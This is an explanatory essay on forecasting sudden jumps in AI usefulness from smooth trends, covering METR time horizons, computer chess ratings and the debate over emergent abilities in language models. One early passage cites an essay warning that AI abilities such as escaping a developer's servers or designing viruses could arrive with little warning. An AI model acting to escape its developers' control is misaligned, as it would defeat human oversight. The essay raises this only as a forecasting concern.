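# Can steady AI capability trends tell us when sudden changes in task performance will come?

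## The argument and the arithmetic of dating a threshold

Researchers compare AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Results tend to climb along fairly smooth curves from one generation of models to the next. One of the best-known curves comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, at which a model has a 50% (or other stated) chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR then estimated when models would manage projects of a week or a month by trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and reading future values off it.

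People who use the models often describe a sudden change instead. Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's view that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the results and continue. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dated the change to November 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models, and quoted Simon Willison on small improvements that tip a model across "an invisible capability line".

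Part of the explanation is that exponential growth adds more each year than the year before. One Useful Thing's *The Twilight of the Chatbots* notes that a company plan from before the winter of 2025 assumed a system good for a couple of hours of work, and a few months later one prompt could yield sixteen hours or more. But bigger steps alone don't make a useless tool useful. For that there has to be a threshold, a level of some measured quantity at which an outcome of interest changes. One Useful Thing's *Gradually, then Suddenly*, an essay from the time of GPT-4o, gives digital cameras as an example. Their resolution had been improving all along, but they were a niche product until it roughly matched that of a typical Polaroid, and within a couple of years they dominated the market.

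Writers on AI sometimes loosely borrow the term "phase transition" from physics for this pattern, meaning a large change in usefulness over a small change in underlying capability. The pattern interests forecasters because the underlying quantity is often measurable years before the jump. Someone in the 1990s could have plotted the resolution of digital cameras and estimated when it would match a Polaroid's. The capabilities of AI agents can also be plotted, but nobody knows what level they must reach for the jump to occur.

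### The argument in four steps

Some forecasters think the curve is useful anyway. Their argument goes like this:

1. The measured trend is stable. The same rate of growth fits old models and new ones.
2. Success on a long task depends steeply on the error rate, the probability that the model makes a mistake on one step.
3. A trend that keeps growing will pass any fixed threshold sooner or later.
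4. So a sudden change in usefulness is foreseeable, even though nobody knows in advance which error rate will trigger it.

The same premises can support a more pessimistic conclusion. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* starts with a hypothetical AI that gains one IQ point a day. It would still go from sometimes outwitting people to reliably doing so in a fairly short period. The essay concludes that abilities such as designing viruses or escaping from a developer's servers could likewise arrive with very little warning.

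The two readings are compatible, because warning depends on someone measuring the right quantity and having some idea of where the threshold lies. The essay notes that there are probably dangerous abilities nobody tracks, and for those even step 1 isn't taken.

### How small errors decide long tasks

Step 2 rests on a short calculation. Suppose a task takes n steps, the agent gets each step wrong with probability e, and any single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then (1 − e)^n. For a task of 100 steps:

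| Error rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

From the top row to the bottom, single-step accuracy rises from 95% to 99.9%. That would look like the tail end of progress on a benchmark of single steps, but on the long task the agent goes from hopeless to fairly dependable. In *Accumulated drift*, Hylak compares agents with an accelerometer, which is useless for tracking position because its small errors add up every second. If errors compound, a small cut in the error rate also has a disproportionately large benefit.

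In the table, success rises most steeply when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, which takes the agent from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time. Halving the error rate from 8% to 4% only lifts success from about 0.02% to 1.7%, which no user would notice. Below 0.5%, the gains shrink again.

The change is less sudden in calendar time than the word suggests. Going from 10% to 90% success takes a roughly 22-fold cut in the error rate, or about four and a half halvings, whatever the length of the task (provided it has many steps). If the error rate halves every four months, this takes 18 months; if it halves every seven, it takes 31. The part users would notice most, say from 20% to 60%, needs fewer than two halvings and takes about seven or twelve months at those rates. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* counts nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet,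 which it describes as somewhat useful for coding, and Claude Opus 4.5, which it says revolutionised the field. That is about what the formula predicts, although the essay chose both labels after the event.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged the formula to find how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. If p is the accuracy on each step and s is the required success rate, the length is ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a 50% success rate, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts errors tenfold and increases the length about tenfold, from about 69 steps to about 693.

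Their formula also gives the step accuracy a model needs for its horizon to keep doubling. Starting from a horizon of one step, the required accuracies are 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and 99%. Over those six doublings the horizon grows 64-fold, while a chart of single-step accuracy appears to level off.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant throughout the task, and that the agent never repairs one. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments show that step accuracy changes as a task goes on. Real agents also catch some of their mistakes before they do harm, so the relevant error rate counts only unrepaired mistakes.

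METR's data provide a rough check on the formula. If it held exactly, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time would be about three times shorter than those it completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that they are four to six times shorter, so success rates change more gradually than the formula predicts. If the horizon doubles every seven months, moving from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a fixed length would take about 16 months, rather than the 11 the formula implies.

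A likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Averaging over such a mixture smooths the curve. A user with one kind of task might see a much sharper switch from failure to success than the average shows.

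Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, connect the compounding formula to step 1. For small error rates e, the horizon is roughly proportional to 1/e. They argue that error typically falls as a power law in computing power, so if computing power grows exponentially, the error rate falls and the horizon rises exponentially too. On this account, the smooth trend and the sudden change are the same process measured on two scales.

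They illustrate it with two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours of work and wants fewer mistakes in each stretch. The other wants the agent to do the longest tasks it can at a tolerable failure rate. The first engineer's measure can't go above 100%, while the second's has no upper limit. The first engineer, whose task is fixed, sees something like a jump.

### From a threshold to a date

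If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, its level at time t is H0 × 2^((t − t0)/D). Here H0 is the level today (at time t0) and D is the doubling time, the calendar time in which the horizon doubles. Call the threshold H*. Setting the level equal to H* and solving for t gives the date of the crossing:

t* = t0 + D × log2(H*/H0)

In words: count the doublings between today's level and the threshold, and multiply by the time each one takes.

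Kwa and colleagues chose a threshold of 167 hours, a human's working month, partly because new employees often begin to produce value after about that long, so an AI with this horizon might pick up the context of a job as a new hire does. The starting level here is 5 hours, close to the 320 minutes that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Going from 5 to 167 hours is an increase of about 33 times, or 5.1 doublings. If D is four months, the horizon reaches the threshold about 20 months after November 2025, in the summer of 2027. If D is seven months, it takes about 35 months, until the autumn of 2028. METR's data have supported both values of D, four months if the fit begins in 2023 and seven months if it begins in 2019.

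Now suppose the threshold is uncertain. Perhaps agents start to replace a month of labour at a horizon of 53 hours, perhaps only at 528. That is a factor of ten, centred on 167 hours:

| Threshold | Doublings from 5 hours | Wait if D = 4 months | Wait if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 hours | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| 167 hours | 5.1 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 528 hours | 6.7 | 27 months | 47 months |

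A tenfold uncertainty about the threshold horizon always equals 3.3 doublings, so it spreads the predicted date over about 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one. Because the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, a forecaster who can't tell whether the change will come at an error rate of 1% or 0.1% faces the same spread.

The argument is strongest when the trend is fast, because uncertainty about the threshold then matters less. If the threshold is uncertain by some factor, the predicted date is uncertain by D × log2 of that factor, where D is the doubling time. If the horizon doubled every five years, tenfold uncertainty would spread the date over more than sixteen years, and the forecast would be nearly worthless. METR made the same point about its own measurements, writing that even a tenfold error in them would move the arrival of a capability by only around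 two years.

A faster trend narrows the forecast window in months, but it shortens the wait by the same proportion. In both columns of the table, the latest date is about twice as far away as the earliest. The forecast is therefore no more precise relative to the time available to prepare.

The starting level is also uncertain, and it enters the formula the same way. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The ends of that interval are 3.5 doublings apart, so the best measurement available at the time was about as uncertain as a threshold known only to a factor of ten. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which used more long tasks, narrowed the interval to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes, or about two doublings.

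This matters less for the trend. Kwa and colleagues point out that the errors are strongly correlated between models, because a test suite that happens to contain easy tasks makes every model look more capable than it is. They trust the slope of the line more than the height of any point on it.

### Three ways it can fail

The formula assumes that the doubling time, D, is constant. Any error in D is multiplied by the number of doublings remaining, so the error in the predicted date is larger for more distant thresholds. Doubling times of four and seven months differ by three months per doubling, which shifts the predicted date by 15 months for the 167-hour threshold and by about 26 months for a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

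The estimated pace depended on the starting point. When METR fitted its line to 2024 and 2025 models only, its estimate for month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier, a larger shift than tenfold uncertainty about the threshold would cause at either pace. Kwa and colleagues calculated an 80% interval for the month-long horizon that was only about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. They warned that it left out future changes in the trend and doubts about realism, which together made up most of their uncertainty. They thought that training for agentic work and automating AI research would probably speed up the trend, while difficulty in scaling computing power further could slow it down.

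Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the older pace, applied to a horizon of about five hours, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She already thought the software engineering forecasts she had made a month earlier were much too conservative. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research group Epoch AI, tests more formally for changes in pace by fitting eight candidate curves to the record, from a constant rate of progress to much faster growth. Choosing a value of D means choosing among curves like these.

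Time horizons measured on benchmarks can also be a poor guide to performance in real jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and computers can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80%-success horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from actual work at two AI companies. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

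Under the dating formula, a constant 33-fold gap would delay the predicted dates by five doublings, or 20 to 35 months, but the argument would still hold. However, Naam reports that the gap is growing. If so, real work has a longer doubling time than the benchmark, and the benchmark's D is the wrong value to use in the formula.

The 167-hour threshold is also about ten times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably, since METR marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

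The threshold for "good enough" depends on how easily a user can check the work, how serious a failure would be and how simple the tool is to use, but the argument also treats it as fixed. *Gradually, then Suddenly* describes a case where capability hardly mattered. GPT-4 had been able to write and run code for over a year when Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained a simpler and faster version of that ability. GPT-4's version had more features, but the simpler one crossed what the essay calls a threshold of use.

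Better automatic tests would lower the threshold in the same way, by catching mistakes that the agent misses. But the threshold can also rise when users who have come to trust an agent with an hour's work start giving it a day's work. The number of steps in the compounding formula then increases as the error rate falls.

Even the date when people notice a crossing depends on more than the model. Fowler observes that the Christmas break of 2025 gave busy programmers a couple of weeks to try tools that had come out in November. Some of the suddenness they reported may be due to the timing of the holiday.

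### That, roughly when, and exactly when

So the argument can support three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that the trend will eventually cross the threshold. This doesn't require knowing where the threshold is, only that the trend keeps rising and doesn't level off first. That it won't level off is an assumption. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing, but it warns that when an S-shaped curve is fitted only to its early half, small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. The data so far can't rule out a plateau just below the threshold.

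To predict a range of dates for a crossing, a forecaster also needs ranges for D and the threshold. Even tenfold uncertainty leaves a window of only one to two years, which is narrow enough for a company or a government to plan around.

To place the crossing within a single quarter, a forecaster would have to know the threshold to within about 30% either way at the four-month pace, or 16% at the seven-month pace, and know today's level and the pace almost perfectly. But METR's improved interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a factor of four, so today's level alone is too uncertain for a forecast that precise.

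Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios and not optimise around a single date. They also note that the field has few forecasts whose outcomes are already known, which makes it hard to judge calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events occur.

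Past cases can fill some of that gap if they show whether the trend was stable up to the crossing, whether anyone named the threshold beforehand, and whether anyone predicted the date.

The middle question is the easiest to fudge. Karpathy spoke of agents crossing "some kind of threshold of coherence", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. Hylak writes of "some critical threshold", and Willison described an invisible line. All three were describing a change that had already happened, and none of them gave a number. A rising curve has a value on every date, so anyone can look back, find its value when people became excited, and call that the threshold. Kwa and colleagues did the harder thing and set a threshold, 167 hours, years before any model was likely to reach it. Games provide older examples of thresholds set in advance, because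 everyone knows long beforehand which opponent the machine has to beat.

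## Computer chess: a steady rating and a known target

Computer chess comes close to ideal conditions for the argument. The opponent to beat was the human world champion, and both the champion and the programs had ratings. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) kept a list of program ratings from 1984 to 2023, calculated from thousands of games. People also made forecasts along the way, and their outcomes are now known.

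### From rating to result

Chess uses the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised to estimate players' strength from their results. The gap between two ratings predicts the expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. If a program's rating is d points above its opponent's, its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or about 91% to 9%. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year on a human whose rating stays the same:

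| Program's rating minus the human's | Program's expected score | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1% | 16 years before parity |
| −400 | 9% | 8 years before |
| −200 | 24% | 4 years before |
| 0 | 50% | parity |
| +200 | 76% | 4 years after |
| +400 | 91% | 8 years after |

A year's rating gain raises the program's expected score by seven percentage points when it is level with its opponent, but by only a third of a percentage point when it is 800 rating points behind. Someone who followed only the results would see almost no change for years, and then see the program overtake its opponent fairly quickly.

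Every 120-point gain in rating doubles the odds, and at this pace a gain of that size takes 2.4 years. The odds therefore grow exponentially when ratings rise linearly, though which of the two measures better represents "capability" is a separate dispute.

### The trend and the target

The top program on the SSDF list had a rating of 1631 at the end of 1984 and 3573 at the end of 2020, an average gain of 54 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* fitted a straight line to the list and found no jump equal to ten years of ordinary progress. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years. Deep Rybka 3 took the lead that year at 3238, about 300 points above the previous leader, but the SSDF had also moved some programs to a faster computer, so better software explains only part of the jump. The top rating then stayed flat for four years. The trend was steady over decades,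 but using it to forecast two or three years ahead could have given badly wrong results.

Kurzweil (1992), in *A Formula for Intelligence*, explained why ratings might rise in a straight line. Chess programs of the time searched through possible moves and replies. Looking one move further ahead took about eight times as much computing, and computing power was growing exponentially, so search depth grew by a constant amount per year. Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, attributed the progress to a handful of good ideas and a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. By Kurzweil's ratio, that increase adds nearly eight moves of lookahead. Kurzweil didn't expect the same approach to work for the board game Go, which he thought needed a kind of pattern recognition that search alone couldn't supply.

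The target, the highest human rating, rose slowly. ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* gives the highest human ratings as 2785 for Bobby Fischer in 1972, 2851 for Garry Kasparov in 1999 and 2882 for Magnus Carlsen in 2014. That is a rise of 97 points in 42 years. Programs gained as much in about two years. The top program had a rating of 3610 by May 2023, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). Carlsen at his peak would expect to score about 1.5% against it.

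### Who forecast what

The first forecast came before there was any trend to extrapolate. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made it on 14 November 1957 in an after-dinner address to the Operations Research Society of America, later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (Open Philanthropy, 2016). An acquaintance who knew chess well recalled laughing at the forecast, and attributed it to a program that Simon had written with Newell and their colleague Shaw (Chessprogramming Wiki, *Herbert Simon*).

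One program's rating can't show how fast programs are improving. Moravec's chart puts the machines of the late 1950s at a rating of about 800, though AI Impacts couldn't find where the early figures came from. To reach the champion's level by 1967, Simon's deadline, programs would have had to gain around 200 points a year, four times their later rate. They reached that level 30 years after the deadline.

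The next ten-year forecast was about a weaker player. In 1968 John McCarthy, another founder of the field, lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, and said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet him 500 pounds that none would, according to the Computer History Museum's *International Master David Levy ponders next move against CHESS 4.6*. The museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as writing that no program before 1977 was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile. Levy won the bet in August 1978. In December 1989 he lost all four games of a match against Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, so McCarthy's forecast was 11 years too early.

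Neither man seems to have used a rating trend. Levy was right about the ten years, but his success was a poor guide to what came next, because results against humans changed little while the programs were far behind. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a 1984 expert panel couldn't agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human.

The panel could have learned more from the ratings. Thompson (1990), in the preface to a collection of papers on computer chess, recalled that the best computers of the early 1980s played at master level, which means a rating of about 2200. They would have been expected to score 3% against a champion rated 2800. At a gain of 45 to 50 points a year, computers would close that 600-point gap in 12 or 13 years, which from 1984 gives 1996 or 1997. This calculation benefits from hindsight, since it uses a pace that later years confirmed.

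By 1990 the experts had changed their minds. The editors of that collection, Tony Marsland and Jonathan Schaeffer, wrote that it might still take a few years to defeat Kasparov but that humans would inevitably have to concede. They gave no date, and they wrote this late in computers' progress towards champion level, after the first grandmasters had lost to machines.

Kurzweil's forecast of September 1992 did use a trend. He wrote that computers had been gaining "a remarkably consistent 45 points each year" and were now rated about 2600, while the world champion was rated 2800. He concluded that it was "only a matter of a few years" before they overtook all humans. At 45 points a year, closing the 200-point gap would take 4.4 years, until February 1997. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997.

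### How good was the trend forecast?

An error of only three months is remarkable, but it was partly luck. Kurzweil committed only to "a few years". His ratings were round numbers, and an error of 50 points in either would have moved the date by 13 months. One success is also weak evidence for a method, particularly because people tend to remember the forecasts that came true.

The 1997 match was also a noisy test, because six games can't settle which player is stronger. Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue 4–2 in February 1996, after losing the first game (Internet Chess Club, 2025). IBM then upgraded the machine heavily, and it won the rematch 3½–2½. If Kasparov had still been 100 rating points stronger in 1997, and two games in five ended in draws, he would have lost a six-game match about one time in nine. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) also notes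 that Deep Blue's win doesn't imply it had the higher rating.

That page dates the crossing to 2006, when Rybka 1.2, rated 2902, became the first program on the SSDF list with a higher rating than any human. The nine-year difference comes mostly from hardware. Deep Blue was a specialised chess computer, while the SSDF tested programs on ordinary machines. At the end of 1992, when Kurzweil put the best computers at 2600, the top program on the SSDF list was rated only 2174. At 45 points a year, the top SSDF rating would reach 2800 in late 2006.

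The same pace and target give two dates nine years apart, and both turned out about right. One is for a machine that IBM built to beat the champion, and the other is for software that an ordinary person could run at home. A forecaster in 1992 who predicted that computers would pass the champion would therefore have needed to specify which kind of computer. The 1992 figure is less certain than it looks, because the SSDF did not calibrate its ratings against human games until 2000.

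Chess therefore strongly supports the claim that computers were going to overtake the world champion, and gives reasonable support for a range of dates. It gives much less support for a forecast of the exact year, even though the threshold was public and the trend had a known cause. The timing also depended on IBM wanting the win enough to pay for the machine, and on Kasparov agreeing to play it.

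### Andy Jones's "Horses"

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in the essay *Horses* (2025) that steady progress can bring sudden equivalence with whatever a technology replaces. jzhao.xyz's *step changes from steady progress* summarises the argument, which has three cases:

- Engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years. For the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. Then 90% of the horses disappeared within a generation.
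- Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for 40 years. A grandmaster who won nine games in ten against them was losing nine in ten a decade later.
- Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was automating Jones's own job. Jones hoped that people would get the two decades that horses had, but expected a lot less.

According to jzhao.xyz, people base their expectations on the flat part of the curve. Because computers take so long to approach the target, people assume that passing it will take a long time too.

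The chess case is broadly right, but a decade is somewhat too short. Going from a 90% score to a 10% score requires a rating change of 763 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. On the SSDF list, a grandmaster rated 2500 would have expected to score 89% against the top program of 1990 and 9% against that of 2006. Jones's decade does fit Kasparov at his peak rating, whose expected score falls from 90% in 1998 to 10% in 2008, but programs gained almost 80 points a year over that period, including the jump in 2008. Kasparov had also already lost to Deep Blue in 1997, the year before that period began.

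The full "sudden" change therefore took somewhere between ten and sixteen years. That is fast compared with the roughly 49 years AI Impacts counts from beginner level to superhuman play, but slow enough that a professional player would have had time to notice.

The horse case shows that a change can be sudden without being predictable. At 20% a decade, engines take 38 years to double in quality. By the dating formula, someone who knew the threshold only to within a factor of ten could have narrowed the date only to a window of about 126 years. People could hardly have used the trend in engines to predict when horses would decline, even though the decline looks inevitable in hindsight.

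Of the three cases, Jones's own job is the closest to what AI forecasters care about, but it is also the least structured. The evidence is one person's experience at the company that makes the model. Nobody had given the job a rating, so nobody could have extrapolated a trend to it, as Kurzweil extrapolated computer chess ratings to Kasparov's.

### Which conditions carry over to office work

A chess rating summarises games won, drawn and lost, so it directly measures what people wanted from chess computers, which was to win games. An AI benchmark is only a proxy for performance in a job, and Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with figures from inside two companies suggests that benchmark results and job performance can differ widely.

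Chess only partly meets this condition, because programs earn most of their rating points against other programs. According to rebel13.nl, one rating list shows a gain of 585 points between 2006 and 2021 and another shows 778, a third more. In *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, Kaufman reported that rating gaps between programs shrank by about a third when he measured them against Lc0, a different kind of opponent. If the growth rate is this uncertain in a game with exact rules and thousands of recorded results, it is probably even more uncertain for agents doing paperwork.

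The champion was also rated on the same scale as the programs, so Kurzweil could measure the gap by subtracting 2600 from 2800. An accounts department has no equivalent number, and the month-long horizon that Kwa and colleagues chose is a reasoned guess at what an employer would need. The champion's rating also hardly changed in forty years, whereas an office can raise its demands as its tools improve.

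A chess program had only one thing to do. Horses were similar, according to jzhao.xyz, because people wanted them only for pulling. Most office jobs combine many tasks. If each task has its own threshold, an agent might take over some of them abruptly while the job as a whole changes gradually. I would then expect a single date for "office work" to be less meaningful than a date for one well-defined task.

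Finally, nobody had to decide whether to trust a chess program. When Deep Thought beat Levy in London, the machine was in Pittsburgh, and a modest player named Peter Jansen sat at the board and relayed its moves. Jansen didn't need to understand or check them, because the rules determined who had won. By contrast, someone who asks an agent to draft a contract has to explain what the contract is for, give the agent access to the right files and read the draft closely enough to catch a bad clause. The agent becomes worth using only when this takes less effort than writing the contract.

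## Abrupt abilities in language models and attempts to predict them

A language model's closest equivalent to a chess rating is its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 1 nat corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token, and a loss of 0.5 nats to 61%.

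Loss falls along a very regular curve called a scaling law. A common form is L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is the amount of computation used in training (the "compute"), b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Each tenfold increase in C shrinks the removable part by the same factor. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, reported only tiny deviations from such curves over several orders of magnitude. They argued that this makes large models a safer investment, because developers can calculate beforehand what they will gain from a bigger budget.

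Scaling up a language model lowers its loss, which is an average over all kinds of text, but users want particular things done. Ganguli and colleagues compared the loss to a seasonal average and a single ability to the weather on one day, which is much harder to forecast.

### Scores that stayed flat and then jumped

Their clearest example was arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) asked different-sized versions of GPT-3 questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?". Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80% right.

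Newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested in this and the other pre-2025 experiments in this section, but the results still show what people could and couldn't predict.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. For each ability they listed the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, at which scores first rose clearly above chance:

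| Task | Model family | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | Gopher | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

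The thresholds span a factor of about 100, or nearly seven doublings of compute. They also differ between model families. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3's accuracy began to rise at about 2 × 10^22 operations and that of Google's LaMDA at about 10^23. Wei and colleagues warned that an ability's threshold isn't fixed, since better training data, for instance, can lower it.

The last row of the table includes Word in Context, a task on which GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3's developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using the same general design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. GPT-3's flat curve was therefore very weak evidence about whether more scale would help.

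GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody could tell how suddenly the rise from 8% to 80% happened within that 13-fold increase in size.

### The mirage argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A common scoring rule, exact string match, gives one point if the whole answer is right and zero otherwise. If an answer has L tokens, each right with probability p, the score is about p^L, so the compounding formula for long tasks applies even to a single short answer.

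To link this to the scaling law, their model assumes that the loss per token falls as a power law in the language model's size. The chance of getting one token right is e^(−loss), and the chance of getting five right is e^(−5 × loss). In the table below, the loss halves from row to row, so under the power law the language model's size grows by the same factor each time.

| Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Expected wrong tokens out of five |
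|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 1 nat | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 nats | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 nats | 78% | 29% | 1.1 |
| 0.125 nats | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 0.0625 nats | 94% | 73% | 0.3 |

The last column falls steadily from the start, while the third column makes it look as if models suddenly become able to do the task. Small tests exaggerate this effect. A model in the second row has about an even chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, and one in the top row would need about 22,000 questions to get one right on average.

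The jump in GPT-3's addition scores becomes a fairly steady rise when accuracy is estimated per digit. If each digit of a four-digit answer is a separate guess, 8% accuracy on whole answers means 53% per digit, and 80% means 95% per digit. The smaller versions, which got less than 1% of whole answers right, were below 32% per digit. This is a rough calculation, because errors aren't independent and GPT-3's tokens aren't always single digits.

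Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models that the public could query, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, from exact match to token edit distance, which counts the token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct an answer. Performance then improved smoothly with model size instead of jumping. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match.

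They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent. These were exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point only if the model puts the most probability on the right option. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps in its scores disappeared as well.

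Finally, they produced jumps on purpose. They trained small image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, then counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff. With a suitable cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

The paper concludes only that some of the abilities people had claimed were emergent appear to be products of the analysis, and that language models might still have others that really are abrupt. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went much further in its article on the work. One subheading reads "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", a claim that results on arithmetic and BIG-Bench can't support.

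### When only the whole answer counts

Jason Wei, the lead author of the emergence paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people often want exactly what the harsh rule measures. For example, a user who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei argues that partial credit for it would be arbitrary and not very useful.

This is right, and it applies with more force when a program has to run or a payment has to reach the correct account. A jump in exact-match accuracy then changes what people can use the model for, however the per-token error rate changed. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves accept that the best metric depends on human preferences, which may have thresholds.

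The smooth measure would still be useful for forecasting if it showed when the harsh one will rise. Wei agreed, but had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could use it that way. His own paper had found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance, but he couldn't tell from this at what model size the scores would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised a similar objection in Quanta Magazine (2024), saying that the mirage paper doesn't explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when.

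Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks where scores with partial credit still rose sharply, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the phonetic alphabet. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tracked models through training on MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark, C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. All three stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved.

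That result seems to count against the mirage argument, since the Brier score is the measure that removed LaMDA's jumps. But the tasks and models differed, so the two findings can both be true. Harsh scoring explains only some jumps, and a forecaster looking at a flat curve doesn't know which kind is coming. Still, the work of Du and colleagues suggests that loss is a better horizontal axis. If an ability appears at a particular loss, and loss follows a scaling law, someone who knew the critical loss could calculate the compute needed to reach it.

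### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known advance prediction of a task score. Shortly after training began, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and the prediction was very accurate. Before training finished, OpenAI also registered predictions of GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short Python functions. It based these on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

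HumanEval has harsh scoring, since a function either works or doesn't. OpenAI made it predictable by transforming the score. It took the logarithm of the pass rate for each problem, averaged over problems, and fitted a power law:

−average(ln(pass rate)) = αC^(−k)

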